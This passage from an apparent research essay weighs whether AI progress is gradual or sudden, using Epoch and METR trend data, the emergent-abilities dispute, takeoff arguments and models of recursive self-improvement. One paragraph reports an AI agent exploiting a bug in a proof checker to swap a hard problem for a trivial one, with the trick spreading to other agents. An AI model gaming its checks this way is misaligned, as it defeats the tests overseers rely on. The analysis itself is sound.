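By AI Impacts' standard, this isn't a discontinuity. The two steps together put AI about 13 months ahead of the earlier trend, and the threshold is ten years. That trend's rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6 to 11 points a year, but even at 6 points a year, the jump is about 1.6 years of progress.

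However, this standard is very lenient for AI. A ten-year jump in those six months would have required the index to rise by about 84 points, which is more than the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023 that scores 96, and the record score in November 2026. AI Impacts designed its thresholds for things like ships and cathedrals, whose records go back centuries. The AI index covers only about four years, so the field could change drastically and still count as gradual under this test.

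Another way to judge the jump is to compare it with the usual scatter around the trend. Epoch drew a line through the record-setting models that don't use long reasoning, with a band that should contain the next such model 90% of the time. In September 2024 o1-mini was inside the band, which ran from about 127 to 138. In December o1 scored 142.7, above the band's upper limit of about 139. So o1 broke with the trend, though by an amount that AI Impacts would ignore.

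More important, the trend got steeper. Epoch's latest lines rise by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 for models with it. Where the second line starts, it is nearly 5 points above the first, a small jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Land speed records also began improving much faster without a large jump. According to AI Impacts, they never jumped ahead by ten years of progress, measured against a straight line through all the records, but their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars.

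The data don't yet show whether progress changed pace sharply in 2024 or has been speeding up smoothly all along. Epoch AI's first analysis couldn't distinguish between these because it compared only a straight line with a bent one. Epoch AI then tried eight kinds of curve, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point and checked how well it predicted the following months. Two separate straight lines, for models with and without reasoning, did best on three of the four measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well.

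The index has continued to climb since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on the line. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. The line predicted about 168 for that date, with a band from 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of the band and came about five months earlier than the line predicted. It could be the start of another faster trend or just an unusually good model, and under AI Impacts' rules it would take a second early record to tell. The comparison is also rough because Epoch has changed how it calculates the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

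### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, uses a scale that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to an AI agent. Agents nearly always do better on tasks that people finish quickly. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

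| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the second by 17. Later estimates are less extreme. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about a sevenfold increase in a year, for a stricter horizon at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

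AI Impacts' test gives a similar result here to the one for the ECI. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was a little over twice as long. That made it one month early at the faster rate and five months early at the slower rate. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. If the figure for Opus 4.5 fell by that much, Opus 4.6 would be two months early at the faster rate and seven at the slower rate. To be ten years early at the slower rate, it would have needed a horizon of about a thousand years of full-time work.

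The longest horizons are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. If an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can't see where it starts to fail and has to estimate the horizon by extending the curve past the data. One or two extra successes can then change the result by many hours. METR says that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the figures from its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. We therefore can't use this series to check whether progress has sped up or slowed since spring 2026.

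### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, seem to show much faster progress, with machines going from very poor to fairly good in under six months. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

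Part of this comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula above. When a test is much too hard for a model, a large gain in ability hardly changes the score. When the test is about the right difficulty, the same gain changes it a lot. To undo this effect, we can convert a score $p$ into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. ARC-AGI-3 went from about −5.3 to +0.5, a rise of 5.8. If we split that rise into six equal steps, the scores would be:

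| Step | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| 1 | −4.3 | 1.3% |
| 2 | −3.4 | 3.4% |
| 3 | −2.4 | 8.4% |
| 4 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 39% |
| 6 | +0.5 | 62.7% |

The first step adds less than one percentage point and the last adds 24, although the underlying progress is the same. A straight line in log-odds between the March and September scores predicts roughly 27% to 32% for July, depending on the exact launch day, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% that month. One score is weak evidence, but it fits steady progress rather than a leap at the end.

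The same three models also look unremarkable on the ECI. They scored 155, 162 and 166, a gain of 11 points in seven months, which is only slightly ahead of the trend.

The rise was still fast, and none of this proves that ability grew smoothly. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a system makes, so the formula for right and wrong answers fits them only loosely. Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. A different harness raised Astra's score to 99.9% on the same day, which added 6.4 to its log-odds, more than all the progress between March and September.

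Scores on older benchmarks have risen sharply in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that models solved 4.4% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. People who looked only at the scores could easily have been surprised by how poorly the models did at first, and then by how quickly they improved.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument, about model size rather than time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, such as some kinds of arithmetic. Scores stayed near chance as the models grew, then rose sharply. If AI abilities generally developed this way, the next model might suddenly gain one that nobody had predicted.

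Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rises mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the rises became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

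This explained many of the graphs well, but it didn't end the dispute. One reason is that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind. For example, a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues also found some sharp rises that remained even with partial credit. They compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by their size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then started to improve.

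In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for several years of its models, in a form called perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Loss alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do, since GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4. Most of the progress between those two models must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

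The graph would also be hard to assess with AI Impacts' test, because if the earlier rate is close to zero, dividing by it makes almost any later improvement look like decades of progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI trends, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on. Thezvi doubts that measurement problems explain the leap, but it seems too early to call the leap a real discontinuity.

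### Is there a threshold for generality?

All of these series measure how well machines do on tests, which isn't quite the same as how general they are. If machines became good at everything once they passed some threshold, we would expect the best model to pull ahead on every kind of task at once. So far this hasn't happened. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the ECI by subject. Astra had the highest overall score and a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

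The acceleration since 2024 may not be general either. Epoch found it on three of four measures, and those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct answers. Progress showed no sign of speeding up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch warns that it has little early data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a change. If the pattern is real, models have improved quickly at the tasks that are easiest to check, and we know much less about the pace elsewhere.

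## Arguments for gradual and for sudden development

People who disagree about the future of AI mostly agree about what it can do now. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. On the risk of human extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the technology's current state but not about how quickly it would become more capable.

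Measurements of past progress can't settle whether future progress will be gradual or sudden, because a smooth trend can break without warning. We also have to ask what might keep progress gradual and what might cause a jump.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano made a well-known case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anybody builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. This is true only if many people are trying to build such systems and a slightly worse version is both possible and useful enough for somebody to pay for it.

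Many people are clearly trying, since several rich companies now compete to release better models every few months.

A slightly worse version may not always be possible, because some technologies have a threshold. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't explode at all. This is why nuclear weapons were so far ahead of the earlier trend in explosives. Whether AI has a threshold like this depends mostly on whether it can improve itself.

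A slightly worse AI might also be useless, since a firm may not want an agent that usually finishes a long job but sometimes ruins it. But the firm can often make such an agent worth using by paying a person to check its work, so there is usually a market for imperfect agents.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff. It reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The two views are compatible because gradual progress can be fast.

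### Many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson expects an AI's ability to be the sum of many separate advances. If each one adds only a little, no team can leap far ahead with a single discovery.

The history of AI software mostly supports the argument for gradual development. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. They attribute most of this to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

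The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows the same pattern. The Decoder's article on a METR study reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. If they had all been the same size, each would have increased the speed by 4.4%. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for every one-percent speedup, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

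The contest is weak evidence about breakthroughs, though, because everyone in it works on the same small task. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, did not come from that sort of tuning. Hanson's argument is also about the size of the steps, not how often they come. If something could find 82 such improvements in a week, training would become 33 times faster within that week.

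### Scarce computing power, data and time

Besides good ideas, developers need chips, data and time to run experiments if they are to improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a shortage of any of these could hold progress back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. A laboratory with twice as many ideas but the same number of chips may just have more experiments waiting to run.

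Data could run short too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text this decade. Models can produce more text, but training them repeatedly on unfiltered output makes them worse. Developers can instead keep only output that passes a test, or let a system learn from practice, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess by playing against itself. Both methods are easiest when a computer can tell good answers from bad ones.

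Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a mathematical version of the argument about time. He models intelligence as skill at choosing which idea to test next. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random, and a fraction $p$ of the ideas are good. The speed advantage of researcher 1 over researcher 2 is then:

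$$M = \frac{q_1 + (1-q_1)\,p}{q_2 + (1-q_2)\,p}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9, $q_2$ is 0.1 and one idea in ten is good. The better researcher chooses a good idea 91% of the time and the worse researcher does so 19% of the time, so the better one makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas get rarer, this ratio rises toward a limit of 9. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose good ideas took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

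This argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could transform medicine or manufacturing in days. It is weaker for AI research, where many tests consist of running a program, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work is the main exception. The researchers in his argument also can't invent a quicker test or run a thousand at once, and a clever AI would probably try both.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors per chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they argue that developers can add artificial researchers much faster than universities can train human ones. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more chips and better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could run 18 times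 as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's effects will spread slowly because people and institutions change slowly. Genewein and colleagues summarise this possibility as one in which AI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies have time to adapt.

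Some evidence points to slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Computers could improve suddenly even if most firms adopt them slowly, and AI developers adopt their own products very quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

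Slow adoption would still matter indirectly, because it would leave developers with less revenue to spend on chips for the next model.

### Humans and apes

Yudkowsky and others have used human evolution as an argument for sudden progress. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a small change to the brain made such a difference, a small change to an AI might too.

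The weak point of this argument is the assumption that human abilities come mostly from the brain. People had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before anyone built a city. Genewein and colleagues argue that since *Homo sapiens* appeared, culture and the division of labour have increased human abilities much more than genetic change has. Einstein couldn't have discovered general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with all the right books.

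A supporter of the argument could reply that the change in the brain made culture possible. That would still be a threshold, and machines might have a similar one. But language models begin with a great deal of human culture, because they learn from what people have written. They mostly can't add to it as they work, because they retain little from one session to the next. If they learned to do that and shared the results among millions of copies, the comparison with early humans would be much closer.

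Christiano raises a different objection, that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction rather than for engineering ability. We therefore shouldn't expect a long series of apes that were each slightly better at technology. AI companies, by contrast, do aim for useful abilities, and they sell the intermediate versions.

### A missing component

A system could also improve suddenly if it had everything it needed except one part. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that shows how this could work. Suppose a process has two necessary stages whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$. The overall efficiency $A$ is then:

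$$A = \frac{1}{1/A_1 + 1/A_2}$$

If $A_1$ is 1 and $A_2$ is 100, the overall efficiency is 0.99. Making the second stage ten times more efficient raises this by less than 1%, while making the first stage ten times more efficient raises it to 9.1. Cunningham and colleagues use the formula to explain why AI research might speed up for a while and then stall, if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. The formula can also explain a stall followed by a speed-up, because years of work on the more efficient stage can produce almost no visible benefit until somebody improves the less efficient one.

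Long-term memory is an obvious candidate for the missing component. Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that today's methods aren't enough for human-level AI, and they list learning from experience as one of the things missing.

However, a new component causes a jump only if it starts working well all at once. Developers already have crude substitutes for memory, such as letting a model search its old notes, and can improve them bit by bit. Genewein and colleagues think current methods may develop fairly smoothly by gaining new components instead of being replaced. Reasoning was a recent addition of this kind, and it caused a jump in 2024 equal to only about a year of progress. A similar or somewhat larger jump from better memory seems quite possible to me.

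### AI that improves AI

The most important argument for sudden progress is that AI could improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the idea further. Yudkowsky (quoted in Luuk) expected that, past a critical point, self-improvement would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

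The argument needs four premises:

1. AI will be able to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. Better AI will do more of this research in the same time.
3. The extra research will more than make up for the problems getting harder.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, will hold the work back.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation doesn't produce an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or if some other input runs short. Good overlooks both possibilities when he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

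*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that governments should take this possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's summary of the same title explains why they find the second premise plausible. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, but developers can copy software and run the copies in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

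Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can help produce its successors: writing better code and designs, producing data that later systems learn from, and dividing work among specialised copies.

### When the loop speeds up

We can use a simple equation to find out when the third premise holds. Suppose that software improves according to:

$$g = R^{\lambda} \cdot S^{-\beta}$$

- $S$ is the quality of the software. If $S$ doubles, the same chips can do twice as much.
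- $g$ is the growth rate of $S$, as a proportion of its current level.
- $R$ is the amount of research effort.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- $\beta$ (beta) is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers, $R$ stays the same and $g$ falls as $S$ rises. This is usual in science, where keeping up the pace takes more and more people.

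Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so we can set $R = S$. The equation becomes:

$$g = S^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and slows down if it is smaller. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. The outcome can depend on quite small differences:

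| | $\lambda = 0.6,\ \beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.6,\ \beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda - \beta$ | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Growth rate after one doubling of $S$ | 7% higher | 13% lower |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | twice as high | a quarter as high |

In both columns, AI has completely automated AI research, but only the first leads to an explosion. In the second, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

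Even an explosion could be hard to detect at first. Suppose software in the first column initially improves at a rate that would double it in a year. After a year, progress would be only about 7% faster, a change too small to detect with today's measurements. Yet in theory, $S$ would become infinite after about 14 years.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. Improvements compound if the number is above 1. The number could exceed 1 before anybody noticed AI development accelerating. Development could also be very fast without the number exceeding 1, for example because companies were buying many more chips.

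One reason real growth can't become infinite is that developers have to train and test a new system before they can use it, whereas the equation lets every improvement help with the next one immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If each cycle took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, though.

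Researchers have tried to estimate the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, which they call $r$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Dong (董) reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper by Chan and colleagues, that studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. If research were fully automated and these returns continued, progress might become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

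The speed depends on more than $r$. In the first column of the table, $r$ is 1.2, but progress would take about 13 years to become ten times faster from the same starting pace. For this to happen in 18 months, the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would have to be larger, or progress would already have to be much faster when the loop closes. Suddenly adding millions of artificial researchers could increase the starting pace if there were enough computing power for their experiments.

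### The same loop with limited computing power

To include experiments, we can let research effort depend on a supply of computing power, $K$, as well as on software:

$$R = S^{a} \cdot K^{1-a}$$

The number $a$ is between 0 and 1 and shows how much of the effort depends on better software. If $K$ is fixed, growth speeds up only if $a\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. For the case that exploded before, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the results are:

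| $a$ | Change in growth rate per doubling of $S$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (experiments don't matter) | +7% |
| 0.9 | +3% |
| 0.5 | −13% |
| 0 (only experiments matter) | −29% |

There is no explosion if $a$ is below about 0.83. Even this may be too optimistic, because in the formula better software can make up for missing chips without limit. If some experiments are indispensable, research effort eventually stops rising, and the growth rate then falls by 29% per doubling, whatever $a$ was before.

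The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well cleverness can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, but nobody knows how far that can go. Cunningham and colleagues report that a study of AI companies tried to measure this and got inconclusive results.

Computing power isn't fixed in practice either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With $a = 0.5$ and that growth, software in the model would eventually improve at a steady rate of about sixfold a year, which is extremely fast but still gradual.

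In a wider loop, AI could earn money that buys more chips, which then produce better AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, report that people who expect very rapid progress also think AI could speed up the design and production of better chips. That seems plausible for design but less so for production because, as Genewein and colleagues note, factories and other physical work can't speed up without limit.

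### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Dong reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, employees first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. GovAI reports that this share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, which is a reason for caution.

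In September OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

These figures are remarkable, but the pace of progress has changed much less, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of it. That isn't surprising. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as slowly as before, the whole job would still take 74% as long, so progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out the help Claude gives people with tasks it doesn't lead. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for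 forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time, saying they should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiplied three quantities together:

$$\text{loop strength} = \underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{x}_{\text{extra research per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{effect of software on ability}}$$

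Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The return to research is 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year. So $x$ has to be at least $1/6.5$, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. At the start of the period between them, coding assistants had no clear benefit. By the end, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, a little under 60% of what is needed.

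This suggests the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. But the paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also gives reasons to think the return on better models is increasing.

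Some of the gains so far may be easy ones that AI can't repeat. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it helps a lot at first and then runs out of apples it can reach. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the code, but the models started from the 78th record, when people had already found most of the easy gains.

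The loop also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. An AI research programme that exploited flaws in its own tests in this way would get higher scores without producing better AI.

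### One jump or several

Chan and colleagues don't claim that an intelligence explosion is certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists what they think could slow or prevent it: limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that everything will change at once when machines reach human level. They think a series of large changes is more likely, as AI contributes to one field after another. But they don't rule out accelerating progress, and they say self-improvement could fizzle out, explode or do anything in between.

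A feedback loop in which AI improves AI research could bring sudden progress in some abilities but only gradual progress in general intelligence. The loop can continue if AI gets better only at that research, which is mostly programming, mathematics and running experiments on computers. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near future than one in broad abilities.

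## General intelligence built from many specialised programs

Malone thinks that real general AI, whenever it arrives, will very likely include a combination of many specialised forms of reasoning. If so, machines could become general one part at a time, which would support the first premise of his argument. But the parts might also achieve very little until somebody finds a good way to connect them, after which the whole system might improve quickly.

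### Minsky's society and IBM's Watson

In Minsky's "society of mind", no single agent is very intelligent, and intelligence emerges from the way they interact. (These agents are much simpler than today's AI agents.)

Malone's example is Watson, which ran thousands of small programs, many of them at the same time on different processors. One *Jeopardy!* question was "President under whom the US gave full recognition to Communist China." As Malone describes it, Watson answered roughly like this:

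1. Some programs proposed the names of American presidents.
2. Others searched encyclopedias and similar sources for "US", "recognition" and "Communist China". They combined the results with common-sense knowledge to propose more answers, probably including officials involved in the announcement.
3. Many programs evaluated different kinds of evidence, and each "voted" for the answers that seemed most plausible.
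4. Watson chose the answer with the highest overall confidence, Jimmy Carter, which was correct.

None of these programs could have played *Jeopardy!* well alone, so Watson is an example of a group doing what its members can't. But its thousands of parts together made another specialised system, which couldn't play tic-tac-toe, rather than a generally intelligent one. To be general, Watson would have needed parts for many other kinds of task and a way to decide which ones to use.

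Malone also calls the brain a collective intelligence, because billions of neurons together do what no single neuron can. But if neurons count as members of a society, so do the units of an artificial neural network, and almost any modern AI is a society of mind by definition. His prediction is therefore only interesting if the parts are separate programs that somebody could add, remove or replace.

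### From AI services to Patchwork AGI

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler developed a version of the idea called "comprehensive AI services". According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), he argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to particular tasks, than from a single all-purpose agent. This suggests fairly gradual progress, because developers can add services one by one. For example, a service that translates contracts is useful even if nobody has built one that checks them.

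Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call their version "Patchwork AGI". They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they suggest that a network of agents may reach this level before any single agent does. In one example, an agent has to produce a financial report. It uses a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. Then it combines the results.

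The main argument that general intelligence could emerge from many specialised programs is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms often buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialised agents. Shared protocols can then connect these agents by letting them find and use one another's tools.

On this account, the change could be gradual, if skills slowly accumulated in the network, or sudden, if somebody introduced a much better "orchestrator", a program that divides up the work and chooses an agent and tools for each piece. A better orchestrator would make many of the skills already in the network more useful at once. The pace also depends on the cost of connecting agents. If it stays high, the network will stay sparse, but if it falls to almost nothing, firms might connect huge numbers of agents in a short time.

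People might not notice when such a network became generally intelligent. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but many companies would own parts of the network, and it's possible that none would test all of it. To detect general intelligence, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes their hypothesis trivial, since a group that can hand anything difficult to a person is easily as general as a person. They count a mixed group as a general intelligence only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents set the objectives and people do narrow jobs for them. This is the reverse of Malone's arrangement, in which people supply the general intelligence.

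The Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* says Google DeepMind researchers accept that there is no convincing evidence of patchwork AGI yet and that AGI could instead arrive as one universal model.

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) makes a similar prediction but bases it on the history of life. It argues that major transitions, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social, and that the next "intelligence explosion" will be too. AGI may then come from societies of agents that can do more than any one model. The comparison is little help in predicting how fast this would happen, because evolution took an extremely long time to produce complex multicellular life, while human culture has changed enormously in a few thousand years.

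### One large model instead of many small programs

Since Watson, developers have had much more success training one large model on very broad data than assembling many programs by hand. GPT-3 learned some translation and arithmetic by learning to predict text, so nobody had to write a separate part for each. A modern language model can answer Watson's question about China and also write a program that plays tic-tac-toe. With a hand-assembled collection, somebody has to add a new part for each new kind of task and make it work with all the others.

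The defenders reply that developers have started to combine parts again, since today's agents join a language model to tools and a memory. Many of the tools, such as search engines, are specialised programs much like Watson's parts. How developers connect the parts also matters a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's score from fairly good to nearly perfect. This is the clearest example so far of how better connections could cause a sudden gain, at least on one benchmark.

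However, the reply only partly supports the society of mind idea. Watson's parts were all specialists, whereas the language model in a modern agent is already fairly general and controls when the specialised tools run. The tools make the agent more capable, but most of its versatility comes from the model. Malone's prediction still looks good, because he claimed only that general AI would *include* a combination of specialised parts.

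### Several agents against one

A group of agents can beat a single agent just by using more computing power, so researchers have to give both the same resources to find out whether working together helps in itself.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this with 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

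- In an *independent* group, the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- A *centralised* group has an orchestrator that divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* group, the agents debate with one another to reach a consensus.
- A *hybrid* group has an orchestrator, but the agents can also exchange messages directly.

Both sides could take the same total number of steps, so a single agent got more steps than each member of a group. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two of the four kinds of group:

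| Task | One agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
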